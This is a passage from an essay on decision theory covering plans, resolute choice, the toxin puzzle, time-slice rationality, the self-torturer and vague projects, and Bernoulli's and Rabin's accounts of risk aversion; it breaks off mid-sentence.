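Finally, the defender can evaluate whole plans instead of single acts. In game theory, a strategy specifies what a player will do at every point she might reach. In *What does Game Theory have to do with Plans?*, Roy (2005) argues that this concept is enough to represent the plans of ideal agents. He thinks intentions have a further role in models of agents with limited cognitive abilities, for whom constructing the decision problem is as important as finding the best move. Bratman's airport trip fits that suggestion, since his plans determine which options he compares. In *Intentions, Decisions and Rationality*, Van Hees and Roy (2007) ask more broadly whether decision-theoretical models adequately represent people who plan in advance and let their plans guide them.

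Choosing a strategy at breakfast usually makes no difference to what the student should do at two o'clock. If her utilities haven't changed and she has learned only what she allowed for, the next step of the best strategy will still be her best act. Judging whole plans conflicts with judging single acts in cases like the immortal woman's, where she gets to drink the wine only if she judges whole plans. Pollock (2003), in *The Logical Foundations of Decision-Theoretic Planning in Autonomous Agents*, accepts that choosing plans by expected value is incompatible with classical decision theory, and concludes that anyone who favours it must first show that the classical theory is wrong where the two conflict. So where judging whole plans does something that judging acts can't, it replaces the EU rule for acts.

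### Ten against eleven

Now suppose that none of these explanations applies. The library is worth 10 to the student and the café 11, including the effort of changing her mind, the effect on her classmate's afternoon and any satisfaction she gets from finishing what she planned. She has already compared the two, perhaps because a friend asked her about it, and has no reason to distrust the comparison. Nothing else has changed since breakfast.

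| Explanation | Where she should go | What would count against the explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Reconsidering is costly | The café, since she has already paid that cost | She keeps plans just as firmly when thinking is cheap |
| Plans help people coordinate | The café, since the figures include those benefits | She keeps plans just as firmly when nobody relies on them |
| She prefers to finish what she planned | The café, if the 10 includes that preference | The preference has to change size from plan to plan to fit her choices |
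| We should judge whole plans or policies | The café, if her policy allows exceptions for known improvements | People with the recommended policy do worse than people who change their plans |

A defender of expected-utility maximisation who wants to conclude that she should go to the library could say that the figure of 10 left out part of her preference for finishing. In that case the figure was wrong, and she is no longer choosing between options worth 10 and 11.

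Or he could recommend never abandoning a plan. But a policy of keeping plans except when she already knows of something better would gain her an extra unit on days like this and lose her nothing on others. The rigid policy does better only if she is a poor judge of which days these are or if rigidity itself brings some reward, and the example excludes both.

Bratman would also say that the student should go to the café. He thinks that someone must reconsider a plan if she would obviously do better to abandon it, even allowing for the time and trouble of reconsidering, and she has no special reason to distrust her judgement. Going to the library anyway would be sub-maximising, like asking the genie for the smaller sum, except that the student can point to her earlier decision. To claim that this decision makes it rational to take 10 instead of 11, we would need a theory on which plans can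 bind people against their present ranking of the options.

### Naive, sophisticated and resolute choice

A person's ranking may also change between making a plan and carrying it out. In one of Bratman's examples, you know that at tonight's party you will want to drink heavily, so this morning you resolve to have one glass. I add the option of staying at home.

```
Morning ─┬─ stay at home
         └─ go to the party ─┬─ have one drink
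                             └─ have many drinks
```

| Outcome | Your utility in the morning | Your utility at the party |
|---|---|---|
| Stay at home | 6 | 2 |
| One drink | 10 | 5 |
| Many drinks | 0 | 8 |

In the 1950s, the economist Robert Strotz studied preferences that change over time, and Peter Hammond later contrasted naive and sophisticated ways of dealing with them.

A naive chooser picks the plan she ranks highest in the morning, which is to go to the party and have one drink, without asking whether she will carry it out. At the party she has many drinks, the outcome she ranked lowest that morning. A sophisticated chooser predicts that she would have many drinks if she went, so she stays at home, for a utility of 6. If she could pay a friend to drive her home after the first drink, and paying lowered her utility by 2, she would do that instead and end up with 8.

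A resolute chooser goes to the party, has one drink and leaves. Edward McClennen defended this way of choosing in 1990. In this example, the resolute chooser does better than the sophisticated one by both of her rankings, since one drink beats staying at home by 10 to 6 in the morning and by 5 to 2 in the evening. (People who violate the sure-thing principle can face similar trees, which is why arguments for that principle often use them.)

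The sophisticated chooser follows the EU rule at both points, given accurate beliefs about what she will do later. The resolute chooser breaks it at the party, where she takes an option worth 5 when she could have had one worth 8. We can count her as a maximiser by adding more than 3 to the value of keeping her resolution, but then we need evidence for the added value besides the fact that she went home sober.

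### The toxin puzzle

*The Toxin Puzzle* (Kavka 1983) describes a case in which you benefit from forming an intention but not from carrying it out. A billionaire offers to pay you a million dollars tomorrow morning if, at midnight tonight, you intend to drink a toxin tomorrow afternoon. The toxin would make you painfully ill for a day but do no lasting harm. A reliable brain scanner will check your intention at midnight. If you have it, the money will be in your account hours before you are due to drink, and you can then change your mind and still keep the money.

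The million is harder to win than it looks, because by the afternoon you will have nothing to gain from drinking. You can't form the intention now and plan to drop it in the morning, since someone who plans to drop it doesn't intend to drink. The contract forbids giving yourself another incentive, for instance by signing away all your assets to your least favourite political party if you don't drink. It also forbids hiring a hypnotist or arranging to forget the facts.

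Say that the million is worth 100 to you and a day's illness costs 1.

| Your intention at midnight | What you do in the afternoon | Result |
|---|---|---|
| To drink | Drink | 99 |
| To drink | Don't drink | 100 |
| None | Don't drink | 0 |

You would get 100 if you intended to drink and then didn't, but you can't plan to do that. A sophisticated chooser foresees that she won't drink, so she doesn't form the intention and gets nothing, while a resolute chooser forms it, drinks and gets 99.

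Kavka argues that we only partly control our intentions. He thinks they are dispositions to act, based on reasons for the act. If they were commands to yourself, you could issue one at midnight and collect the money. The money is a strong reason to intend to drink, but you have no reason to drink, so you can't form the intention, or can do so only with extreme difficulty. He compares intentions to beliefs, which we can't adopt at will because our evidence constrains them.

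McClennen thinks you should drink. He argues that Bratman's own framework supports this, because tonight's self and tomorrow's self face a coordination problem that a policy of not reconsidering would solve. David Gauthier proposed a condition that leads to the same answer. *How Can Intentions Make Actions Rational* (Mintoff 2002) quotes him as saying that it is rational to make a commitment and abide by it, even if some other act would then be better, provided you expect your life to go better than if you had made no commitment. Drinking meets this condition, because you end up with 99 rather than the 0 you would have had without the commitment.

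The student's choice between 10 and 11 fails Gauthier's condition. Without a plan, she could have gone to the café for 11, so keeping the plan leaves her worse off than never having made one. The condition therefore gives plans much less authority than it first seems to. It supports acting against your present ranking when making the commitment has already benefited you, as with the billionaire, or has opened an option you would otherwise have had to avoid, such as the party.

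### Worshipping the rule

One objection to resolute choice is that when the afternoon comes, the chooser already has her million and knows that drinking will only make her ill, so she has no reason to go through with it. J. J. C. Smart raised this kind of objection against utilitarians who judge acts by rules and rules by their consequences. Suppose keeping promises generally has good consequences, but breaking one particular promise, made to a dying man on a desert island, would do more good. In Smart's view, someone who accepted the rule only for its consequences and still keeps this promise is guilty of superstitious rule-worship.

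McClennen can reply that people who reason as Smart recommends never get the million. That is true, but it shows only that being resolute is advantageous. It doesn't follow that drinking the toxin is rational, just as a reward for believing that the moon is made of cheese wouldn't make the belief reasonable. The dispute is about whether a good reason for adopting a policy is also a reason for each act that the policy requires.

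Bratman answers no, at least for people who want to justify both their policies and their acts. He therefore confines his two-level theory to cases in which habit settles whether someone reconsiders. The habit no longer applies when it is obvious to the person that sticking to the plan would be worse. He suggests that the engineer of an artificial planning system needn't accept this restriction. She can install the policy that works best in the long run, because she isn't trying to apply a policy while resisting her own argument for it.

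### Holding out against temptation

This restriction makes willpower puzzling. At the party, too, it may be obvious to you that you would now prefer to drink more, but leaving after one glass seems to be a clear example of rational self-control.

*The Normative Power of Resolutions* explains that we make a resolution when we expect something, such as laziness or temptation, to stand in the way of acting. It would be silly to call an intention to cook pizza rather than pasta a resolution. The philosopher Richard Holton defends willpower by arguing that it can be rational to keep a resolution by refusing to reconsider it, because temptation tends to distort judgement.

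A defender of EU theory can accept much of this. If the wine and the company would lead you to conclude "drink more" whether or not it was a good idea, then reconsidering gives you no useful information and may leave you much worse off the next day. Refusing to reconsider then has the higher expected utility, judged by the preferences you had before the party. This explanation no longer applies once you have reconsidered. Bratman thinks that people often do reconsider when tempted, and that they can still rationally hold out.

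*Rational Capacities, Resolve, and Weakness of Will* (Cohen and Handfield 2010) treats resolve, the capacity to maintain one's intentions, as a rational capacity in its own right. On this account, someone can be weak-willed without acting against her better judgement. The drinker at the party is an example if, by then, she sincerely thinks that another drink is best. EU theory, applied to her preferences at that moment, gives no grounds for criticising her.

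Bratman's later answer is that people can care about governing their own lives over time. He compares a person's plans to a shared activity. When two people paint a house together, each intends to do it partly through the other's intentions, and their detailed plans fit together. Your resolution this morning and your conduct tonight can be related in the same way, so that you act "together" with yourself. Bratman doesn't treat this as the bargain between your morning and evening selves that McClennen proposed, because the morning self will no longer be around to respond if the evening self breaks it.

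If you care about this enough, say by 4 units, one drink is worth 9 at the party and many drinks 8, so you leave after one glass without acting against your ranking. This is again the preference for finishing, but Bratman gives it a purpose beyond tidiness and limits it in two ways. Other concerns can outweigh it, so he doesn't claim that it always overcomes temptation. It also counts only if keeping to the plan fits with how you will see the matter later. You will be glad the morning after the party that you left, but Bratman assumes you would regret drinking the toxin, so self-governance gives you no reason to drink it.

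Bratman's account depends heavily on that last assumption. Someone who became a millionaire because she was the kind of person who would drink might look back on her day in bed with satisfaction. In that case, Bratman's account seems to allow her to drink. *Resolution and Resolve* (2023) adds a practical worry about theories that explain resolutions by adding a second layer of intentions or desires. Temptation makes the reasons for giving in especially vivid, so the second layer may be too weak just when we need it.

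The appeal to self-governance is more convincing when the person's ranking doesn't settle the choice. Jean-Paul Sartre described a young man who had to choose between staying with his mother and joining the Free French, and who could find no common measure for the two. Suppose he decides to stay, then changes his mind for no new reason. Each decision is permissible taken alone, but by wavering he fails to govern his life over time. The house seller who turned down $150,000 to wait for a higher price, then took $149,000 an hour later, wavered in the same way. If she had treated her decision to wait as settled, she would have avoided the loss without choosing an option she ranked lower. So a defender of maximisation who gives up completeness can let past decisions guide people when their preferences don't settle a choice.

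### Only the present counts

Hedden, in *Time-Slice Rationality*, denies that the past has any such authority. He holds that the attitudes you ought to have now don't directly depend on your attitudes at other times, and that your beliefs about your own past and future attitudes should play the same role as your beliefs about other people's. Past attitudes matter only through their effect on your present state of mind. The student may, for example, treat her memory of deciding on the library as evidence that it was a good idea, just as she might treat a sensible friend's advice.

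The paper is about belief. Its main argument uses a machine that scans a woman in New York, destroys her body and creates exact duplicates in Los Angeles and San Francisco. Philosophers disagree about whether either duplicate is the same person as the original. Hedden argues that we don't have to settle this to know what the duplicates should believe, because that depends only on the evidence each now has. If we extend the argument to action, what a duplicate of the student should do depends only on what she now believes, wants and intends, whether or not she is the person who made the plan at breakfast.

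Hedden's view suits a defender of EU theory, who can then judge each choice by the person's beliefs and preferences at the time. The defender can say that the resolute chooser makes a mistake in drinking the toxin, and that the sophisticated chooser who misses out on the money is unlucky. Two people who each do what is best given their own beliefs and preferences may both end up worse off than if they had cooperated, and we don't conclude that either was irrational. The same could be true of one person on two different days. DiGiovanni's *Against dynamic consistency* uses Hedden's view in this way to question whether rationality requires consistency over time.

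Constantly changing one's mind seems irrational, which is an obvious difficulty for the time-slice view. Hedden imagines Fickle Frank, a physicist who adopts a different interpretation of quantum mechanics at every meal. Hedden thinks Frank goes wrong because his evidence stays the same, and the same evidence supports the same beliefs, whether in one person at different times or in different people. That may be right about physics, but it doesn't apply to Sartre's young man, whose reasons permit either choice. Nothing in his state at any one moment explains what is wrong with wavering. A time-slice theorist has to say that nothing is wrong with it, or that he is merely unlucky if it leaves him worse off.

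Long projects raise a related problem. The Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews review of Hedden's *Reasons without Persons* points out that someone who wants a degree has to choose a subject and pursue it for years, which seems to require a stable commitment. *Time-slice rationality and filling in plans* (2017) argues for at least one norm that applies over time, which is to fill in the details of one's partial plans. For example, a student who has planned to spend an afternoon reading must at some point decide what to read.

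Requirements on a person's present attitudes may explain part of this. If the student intends to read and believes that she must now choose a book, failing to choose one is incoherent at that moment. Ferrero (2014) shows how stability could arise in the same way. If a person keeps judging that one course is best, and is under pressure at each moment to intend what she judges best, her intention will be stable without a separate requirement of stability. In *Mental Processes and Synchronicity* (2016), Hedden allows that there may be requirements on processes such as reasoning, provided they derive from more basic requirements on attitudes at a single time. But a degree or a book leaves open exactly when each part has to be done, and in *Precis of rational powers in action* (2023), Tenenbaum argues that we can dispense with intentions for the future once we have a proper account of such extended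 actions.

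## Long projects with no exact standard of success

A student can take almost any single afternoon off without harming her chances of a degree, but if she takes them all off, she will fail. Yet if she does whatever is best at each moment, it seems she will take every afternoon off. Tenenbaum accepts that a maximiser can explain most everyday satisficing by the time and trouble it saves. But he argues that when a project takes a long time and has no exact standard of success, maximising can't explain why we should settle for enough or why we should keep going.

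### The self-torturer

In *The puzzle of the self-torturer*, Quinn (1990) imagined someone wearing a device that sends an electric current through her body. Its dial runs from 0 (off) to 1,000. Once a week she can try out all the settings, and then she either stays where she is or moves up by one for $10,000. She can never move back down. She can't feel any difference between one setting and the next, but the highest settings are agonising.

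At setting 0, she can have $10,000 for a change she won't notice, so she turns the dial. The same reasoning applies at every later setting. If she follows it to the end, she will have $10 million and be in permanent agony, and she would gladly give back all the money to return to 0.

So she prefers 1 to 0, 2 to 1, and so on up to 1,000 over 999, yet she prefers 0 to 1,000. These preferences violate transitivity, as Herb's preferences about shares did, so no utility function fits them. Unlike his, though, her preferences seem ordinary. Most people would take $10,000 for a change they can't feel, and most wouldn't accept lifelong agony for any sum. Quinn, quoted in Futility Closet's *The Puzzle of the Self-Torturer* (2013), says most of us are in a similar position with food, smoking and idleness. For example, one more bite won't make us look fatter, but a great many bites will.

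Expected-utility theory implies that she is irrational. Tenenbaum and Raffman (2012), in *Vague Projects and the Puzzle of the Self-Torturer*, object that this verdict doesn't explain what is wrong with her preferences. They don't think dropping transitivity would solve the problem either. The philosopher Duncan MacIntosh argues that someone with circular preferences can rationally act on each of them in turn. But that would take her to setting 1,000, which she would never choose if she could pick any setting on the dial.

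They also imagine a man who faces the same offers as the self-torturer but forgets each one afterwards, never expects another, and thinks his pain comes from an injury. If he ends up in agony, he seems unlucky rather than irrational. The self-torturer's mistake must therefore have something to do with knowing that the offers form a series.

### Projects without a last chance

Tenenbaum and Raffman compare her problem to writing a book. A book takes many short stretches of work, and you could skip any one of them and still finish. On many occasions you would rather do something else, because that stretch is so unlikely to matter. But if you did something else on all those occasions, you would never finish the book. Suppose that one Sunday you put down the newspaper to go back to work, and you later finished the book. You could have read one more article and still finished, but it would be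 strange to regret going back when you did.

If seven shops on your way home sell milk and you have passed six, you must stop at the seventh to buy any. Writing a book is different, because there is no minute at which typing is your last chance to finish, or at least none that you could identify.

Tenenbaum built a general theory on this structure in his 2020 book *Rational Powers in Action*, and called it the extended theory of rationality. It starts from actions that take time, such as baking a cake, rather than from preferences at a moment. Tenenbaum's baker takes a break to listen to the radio. At each moment she would rather listen for another millisecond, which will make no difference to the cake, but if she listens for too long the whipped eggs will turn to mush. A rule of always doing what she most prefers at that moment would leave her without a cake. A rule that fixed an exact moment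 to stop would demand more than the cake needs. Tenenbaum concludes that a rational person with such an end

- may act against her preference at a given moment in order to pursue the end, and
- must use this permission at some of those moments, so that she achieves it.

The requirement applies to the afternoon as a whole. The baker could break it without acting irrationally at any moment, since she was free at each one to go on listening. So Tenenbaum claims that someone's rationality over an interval doesn't depend only on her rationality at each moment within it. The decision theorist Paul Weirich, whom Tenenbaum and Raffman quote, holds the opposite view. Under his principle, someone should swim the English Channel only if starting, continuing at each moment and finishing are each the best thing to do at the time.

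The self-torturer has two such projects: to live a life relatively free of pain and to make enough money. The first permits her to refuse an offer, but the second requires her not to refuse too early. She is rational if she stops at any point that leaves her with an acceptable combination of pain and money.

Tenenbaum and Raffman disagree with Bratman about whether the self-torturer needs a plan. Bratman thinks she should decide on a setting in advance, say 25, and stop there, because if she goes past it she will probably continue to the last setting. Tenenbaum and Raffman think she doesn't need a plan, and ask what she has done wrong if she stops at 26 instead, with more money and no noticeable increase in pain. Mayr (2023) defends Bratman in *The action-guidingness of rational principles and the problem of our own imperfections*, with an argument that a maximiser can accept in full. Because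 the end is so terrible, even a risk of not stopping later is a strong reason to stop at 25, and if she can be sure of stopping in time, she never needed the plan.

Tenenbaum's account also covers the student at two o'clock. She may walk past the café because an afternoon in the library is part of getting her degree, even if that one afternoon makes no difference. This explanation does not rely on her decision at breakfast.

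On Tenenbaum's account, satisficing can also be more than a shortcut. Suppose Mary wants to sing and to train for a marathon, and can't do both at once. Tenenbaum suggests that she aim for enough singing given that she also trains, and enough training given that she also sings. Another second of singing will never ruin her training, so no amount of singing is the most she can fit in. For ends like these, Tenenbaum says, "maximizing is literally impossible", and aiming for enough is correct even for someone with unlimited powers of calculation.

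### Small steps and small harms

A maximiser can begin by arguing that some of the self-torturer's steps do increase her pain. Frank Arntzenius and David McCarthy suggested in 1997 that she spend a trial period describing the pain at each setting many times, in different orders, and then look at the records. She might call the pain moderate 3.7% of the time at one setting and 4% at the next, and slight the rest of the time. She can't feel the difference when she compares the two settings, but the records give her reason to expect slightly more pain at the higher one. Since she describes settings 0 and 1,000 quite differently, the frequencies must change somewhere in between.

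Quinn hoped to avoid this with increases in current so small that no indirect comparison could detect them either. Tenenbaum and Raffman reject Arntzenius and McCarthy's solution, but they show that Quinn's version is impossible. Suppose neighbouring settings feel the same, and no third setting ever feels the same as one but different from the other. Then 1 feels the same as 0 and 2 feels the same as 1, so 2 must feel the same as 0, and so on up to 1,000.

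The maximiser can also add up the steps. If the value of ending at setting 1,000 is the sum of the self-torturer's gains and losses at each step, and every step is a net gain, then the total must be a gain. But she considers it a terrible loss, and would return all $10 million, or $10,000 for each step, to escape the pain. So at least one step must be a net loss.

Tenenbaum and Raffman reply that she may care only about how the pain feels now, not how she would describe it on other occasions. They add that the increases in pain needn't be imperceptible. In their version each turn pays $100,000, which seems worth a slight but noticeable increase. Neither reply explains how a thousand gains could add up to a loss. Tenenbaum and Raffman have to deny that she evaluates the whole by adding up the gains, and they do. They think money can compensate her for pain only up to a vague threshold.

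Tenenbaum and Raffman's argument is more persuasive when they replace tiny harms with tiny risks. Suppose each cigarette has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a fatal cancer, however many you have already smoked, and each gives the same pleasure. The risk is about 1% for a hundred cigarettes and about 63% for ten thousand. Many people would accept the first risk and refuse the second. But if the first cigarette is worth its risk, so is every later one, because the choice is the same each time. A maximiser with stable preferences must therefore always smoke or never smoke, unless she is indifferent. They think that someone who smokes a few cigarettes and then quits to protect her health is perfectly rational.

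This result depends on the pleasure never fading. If it fades, a maximiser can recommend a few cigarettes and no more. In another of their examples, the maximiser's answer even seems right. A parent who maximises can leave a child unstrapped on a short drive only if he would do the same on every similar drive, and most parents would conclude that they never should.

### A best stopping point that nobody can find

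Elson (2016), in *Tenenbaum and Raffaman on Vague Projects, the Self-Torturer, and the Sorites*, argues that these puzzles are versions of the paradox of the heap, or sorites. The paradox starts from the plausible principle that removing one grain never turns a heap of sand into something that isn't a heap, which, applied repeatedly, implies that five grains are a heap. Philosophers disagree about how vague words work, but they widely agree that the principle fails for some grain, although it is either unknowable or indeterminate which one. On Elson's view, the claim that one more turn of the dial is always worth it is false in the same way.

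Elson uses the example of a shepherd who wants to build a cairn, a pile of stones that marks a path, before nightfall. In a precise version, a cairn needs 15 stones and is worth 200 units to him. He has ten hours. Each stone takes half an hour and loses him 4 units, because he misses an episode of his favourite television show, and once he starts he can't stop.

| He starts after | Stones by nightfall | Result |
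|---|---|---|
| 0 hours | 20 | 200 − 80 = 120 |
| 2.5 hours | 15 | 200 − 60 = 140 |
| 3 hours | 14 | −56 |
| Never | 0 | 0 |

Waiting another half-hour is better at every point except one, which comes after two and a half hours. Elson argues that there is still an exception if "cairn" is vague, but the shepherd can't say when it comes.

Tenenbaum and Raffman had denied that the self-torturer's problem was of this kind, because she is asking whether a little more pain is worth the money, not where bearable pain ends. Elson answers that "worth the money" can be vague too. In Elson's model, each higher setting adds 5 units of utility from money and increases the disutility of the pain by about a third. With these figures, the best setting is 10, and from 16 onwards she is worse off than at 0.

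If a best stopping point exists but a maximiser doesn't know where it is, she can treat its location like any other uncertainty. Suppose the baker's radio programme lasts an hour, each minute of it is worth 1 to her, and an acceptable cake is worth 100. A break of up to 20 minutes is certain to be safe. After that, the chance that she has ruined the cake by minute *t* is ((*t* − 20)/40)², which reaches 100% at the end of the programme.

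| Length of break | Chance that she has ruined the cake | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|
| 20 minutes | 0% | 20 + 100 = 120 |
| 28 minutes | 4% | 28 + 96 = 124 |
| 40 minutes | 25% | 40 + 75 = 115 |
| 60 minutes | 100% | 60 + 0 = 60 |

She can work out that the best break is 28 minutes long without knowing the last safe moment. So even if nobody could know that moment, as Tenenbaum adds, this isn't a problem for the maximiser.

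*Do we have Vague Projects?* (2016) denies that the ends of such projects are vague. It would be strange for someone writing a book to aim for a vague standard of "good enough", and our interest in avoiding pain is a matter of degree. If that is right, an hour spent reading the newspaper may make the book very slightly worse, and the writer can weigh that loss against the pleasure of reading.

Tenenbaum's main reply concerns single offers. Suppose that 10 really is the self-torturer's best setting, and that another man with the same preferences and wealth has never worn the device but has back pain exactly as bad as setting 10. Researchers offer him $100,000 to test a cosmetic that will make his pain as bad as setting 11. He wouldn't feel the difference, and he will never get another such offer. A maximiser has to say the man should refuse, since he faces the same two outcomes as the self-torturer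 at setting 10. Tenenbaum finds this completely unwarranted. On Tenenbaum's theory, the man can take the money because a single offer doesn't threaten his aim of a relatively pain-free life.

This is a serious objection, but it comes close to assuming its conclusion. If the man should accept a single offer at every level of pain, then he prefers every setting to the one below it, which is what the maximiser denies. Elson's account also suggests why refusing seems so odd. Nobody could identify the first offer to turn down, just as nobody could identify the grain that mattered.

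### Doing enough

A maximiser can also question whether Tenenbaum's rule would help anyone with a long project. Mayr considers someone who wants to read *War and Peace* over the summer but would rather swim whenever he thinks of reading. The theory permits him to swim each time, so it seems to give him no guidance at any moment when he could act on it. Tenenbaum's book describes an author who wastes his first days watching football, then adopts better habits and finishes. Tenenbaum counts him as rational throughout. Mayr objects that during those first days the author couldn't have known whether he was being rational.

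Mayr also criticises a reader who knows he is a procrastinator and puts the novel off anyway, even if he ends up reading it because a broken leg keeps him from swimming. A maximiser can easily explain this mistake, since waiting lowered the chance that the reader would ever read the novel.

Paul (2023), in *Rational powers and inaction*, asks how people can avoid delaying too much, and suggests that it may be best to follow a stricter rule than the theory can justify. She adds that the theory doesn't restrict how we revise conflicting ends. Someone could keep lowering her standards until she met them all, much as a satisficer could set "good enough" at whatever she had already chosen. Tenenbaum treats some habits of this kind, such as a coward's habit of dropping every dangerous project, as defects of the will that break no principle of rationality.

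Tenenbaum's theory also has a problem with redescription. One of its principles makes it irrational to pursue an end while knowingly failing to take sufficient means to it. Brunero, in *The Extended Theory of Instrumental Rationality and Means-Ends Coherence*, tests this principle with Patty, who heads a philosophy department and wants permission to hire a logician. She refuses to use the only method she knows would work, which is blackmailing the dean. Instead she lobbies a committee and writes a detailed request, which might not succeed. Tenenbaum can avoid calling her irrational by saying that her end is only to *try* to get the hire. But the same description excuses another Patty, who could get the hire by collecting some paperwork from the mathematics building and won't go because she has a phobia of the place.

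This difficulty also applies to the self-torturer. As Paul notes, most of us know of no sure way to avoid chronic pain, so on Tenenbaum's account we are only trying to avoid it. It is unclear how much we must do to count as trying.

None of this proves the maximiser right. White (2017) finds both Tenenbaum and Raffman's solution and the more common plan-based solutions incomplete.

### Impossible, or only undetermined?

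A maximiser might ask the self-torturer to rank whole courses of action instead of single steps. She could pick her favourite of all 1,001 stopping points, say 25. But if she would still take 26 when 25 and 26 were the only options, she violates property α, as Sen's guest did with the cake. Ranking whole courses therefore helps only if she gives up some of her step-by-step preferences.

Tenenbaum's deeper objection is that her ends may not determine any such ranking. He asks whether a life in which he reads 3,182 novels and barely does his job is better than one in which he reads 3,181 and does it slightly better. A decision theorist could extract a ranking by asking him enough hypothetical questions, a method that goes back to Frank Ramsey. Tenenbaum replies that his answers might not reflect anything significant about him. That is a good reply to a realist about utility, who needs the answers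 to reflect something that already existed. A constructivist can build utilities out of the answers, but must explain why someone without such preferences ought to acquire them.

Tenenbaum accepts some rankings. Someone building a house has reason to prefer bricks to straw, and a walker has reason to prefer a hike that is better in every way she cares about. People can also adopt the further aim of putting one end before another, as when a father leaves an important football match to comfort his child. In such cases Tenenbaum's theory and the maximiser's can agree.

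A maximiser who has already given up completeness can accept much of the rest. Suppose that in Elson's model the self-torturer has no settled view of what the money is worth within a range of 3 to 8 units per setting. Each value in that range has its own best setting, so she may stop anywhere from 8 to 12. This gives her some latitude without requiring a plan, and she is still not permitted to go on into agony. Tenenbaum thinks repairs like this miss the main problem because they still start from preferences. They also make the step from 12 to 13 a definite mistake, even when it is offered on its own. The maximiser can reply that the limits of the range are vague too, but then her theory no longer sets an exact limit on what is permitted.

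Tenenbaum's argument therefore doesn't show that maximising is impossible. An hour contains 3.6 million milliseconds, and anyone with complete and transitive preferences among that many stopping times has a best one, or several tied for best. The baker can always listen for another millisecond, but this rules out a best time only if another millisecond is always better, which the maximiser denies. Tenenbaum has a stronger argument when he says that our ends are often too indeterminate to produce such preferences. Few people could say how many minutes of radio a slightly drier cake is worth, and it is hard to see why that would make them irrational. For such people, the maximising rule can exclude some choices as too early or too late, but it can't select one from the rest.

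## Risk aversion as diminishing utility of money

Almost everyone prefers more money to less, so choices about money rarely raise the baker's problem of having no settled ranking. Yet many people turn down bets that would make them richer on average. Defenders of expected utility usually explain this by saying that each extra pound matters less than the one before.

### A pauper, a coin and a square root

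Daniel Bernoulli gave this explanation in a Latin paper of 1738, which appeared in English as *Exposition of a New Theory on the Measurement of Risk* (Bernoulli 1954). He imagined a very poor man with a lottery ticket that has an even chance of paying 20,000 ducats or nothing. The average payout is 10,000 ducats, but Bernoulli thought the man would be wise to sell the ticket for 9,000 and a rich man would be wise to buy it at that price, because a thousand ducats mean more to a pauper than to a rich man.

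His cousin Nicolas had posed a harder case. Someone tosses a coin until it lands heads, and pays you 1 ducat if that happens on the first toss, 2 if on the second, 4 if on the third, and so on. Every possible toss adds half a ducat to the average prize, so the average is infinite, yet no sensible person would pay 20 ducats to play. In 1728 the mathematician Gabriel Cramer suggested that the satisfaction money brings might grow with the square root of the amount, which would make the game worth less than 3 ducats.

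Suppose a woman's utility is the square root of her money in pounds, and she has an even chance of ending up with £0 or £100. Her expected utility is

0.5·√0 + 0.5·√100 = 5

A sure £25 also has a utility of 5, so £25 is her certainty equivalent, the sure sum she finds as good as the gamble. The gamble pays £50 on average. The £25 difference between that average and her certainty equivalent is her risk premium, the most she would give up on average to avoid the risk.

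A utility curve on which each extra pound adds less than the one before is concave. With any such curve, a sure sum is better than a gamble with the same average. The economists Kenneth Arrow and John Pratt measured how strongly a curve bends at a level of wealth *w* by

A(w) = −u″(w)/u′(w)

where u′ is the slope of the curve and u″ is the rate at which the slope changes. Dividing by the slope removes the arbitrary unit of utility. If one person's measure is higher than another's at every level of wealth, she will pay a larger premium to avoid any given gamble.

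For square-root utility, the measure is 1/(2w), so it halves when wealth doubles. If the woman has £10,000, she would pay about £670 to avoid an even chance of winning or losing £5,000, but only about 25p to avoid the same chance of winning or losing £100.

### One curve for every gamble

Expected-utility theory doesn't require a concave utility curve. According to Baccelli's *Risk attitudes in axiomatic decision theory* (2017), only the expectation formula is essential to the model. Someone who likes risky bets has a curve that gets steeper as wealth increases. In 1948, Friedman and Savage used a curve that bends both ways to represent people who insure their houses and also go to casinos. So the theory can accommodate both someone who takes an even bet for £100 and someone who refuses it.

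The explanation still has content, because one utility curve must fit all of a person's gambles. Bernoulli assumed that the utility of a small gain is inversely proportional to what one already owns, which makes utility the logarithm of wealth. His merchant has a cargo worth 10,000 rubles on its way from Amsterdam to St Petersburg, a route on which 5 ships in 100 are lost. If insurance costs 800 rubles, the merchant should buy it only if the rest of his fortune is less than 5,043 rubles. If it costs 600, the limit rises to 20,478. The same curve also implies that a merchant should divide his goods between ships. If a man has 4,000 ducats at home and goods worth 8,000 abroad, and one ship in ten sinks on the way, 7,200 ducats' worth will arrive on average whether he uses one ship or two. But the shipment is worth 6,751 ducats to him if he uses one ship and 7,033 if he divides the goods equally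 between two.

We can also test whether any curve fits someone without assuming its shape. Suppose she tells us that

- an even chance of £0 or £100 is worth £25 to her,
- an even chance of £0 or £25 is worth £6.25, and
- an even chance of £25 or £100 is worth £56.25.

Suppose someone values an even chance of £0 or £100 at £25, an even chance of £0 or £25 at £6.25, and an even chance of £25 or £100 at £56.25. If £0 has utility 0 and £100 has utility 1, then £25 has utility 0.5, £6.25 has 0.25 and £56.25 has 0.75. An even chance of £6.25 or £56.25 therefore has an expected utility of 0.5, so she must value it at £25. If she values it at £20 instead, no utility function for money fits her choices, as long as £25 counts as the same outcome in every gamble.

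### Rabin's theorem

Matthew Rabin's *Diminishing Marginal Utility of Wealth Cannot Explain Risk Aversion* (2000) proves that a utility curve which explains people's caution about small bets also implies absurd caution about large ones. Suppose a woman would refuse an even chance of losing $100 or gaining $110, no matter how rich she was. If she maximises the expected utility of her total wealth and her utility curve is concave, she must also refuse an even chance of losing $1,000 or gaining any sum, however large.

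To see why, let *r* be the utility she would lose if she lost $100 now.

1. She refuses the small bet, so gaining $110 is worth at most *r* to her.
2. She would refuse again if she were $110 richer. So the next $110 is worth no more to her than the last $100 of the first $110. Since the curve gets flatter, that $100 is worth at most 10/11 of the whole $110. The second $110 is therefore worth at most 10/11 of *r*.
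3. Each further $110 is likewise worth at most 10/11 as much as the one before. The sum *r*(1 + 10/11 + (10/11)² + …) is 11*r*, so no gain can be worth more than that, however large.
4. Losses grow in the opposite way. Losing $200 costs her at least 2*r*, because the curve is at least as steep lower down. If she were $200 poorer, she would still refuse the small bet, so losing another $100 would cost her at least as much as gaining $110 would bring, and therefore at least 1.1*r*. Each further $200 costs at least 1.1 times as much as the $200 before. Losing $1,000 thus costs at least 2*r*(1 + 1.1 + 1.1² + 1.1³ + 1.1⁴), or about 12.2*r*.

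She would lose at least 12.2*r* and could gain at most 11*r*, so she must refuse. In *Small- and Large-Stakes Risk Aversion*, Cox and Sadiraj give a simpler but rougher proof of the same result for a loss of $1,680.

Even slighter caution has strange consequences. Someone who always refuses to risk $100 for $101 must refuse to risk $10,000 for any sum.

A sensible curve would make people accept the small bet. On Bernoulli's logarithmic curve, a woman refuses to risk $100 for $110 only if

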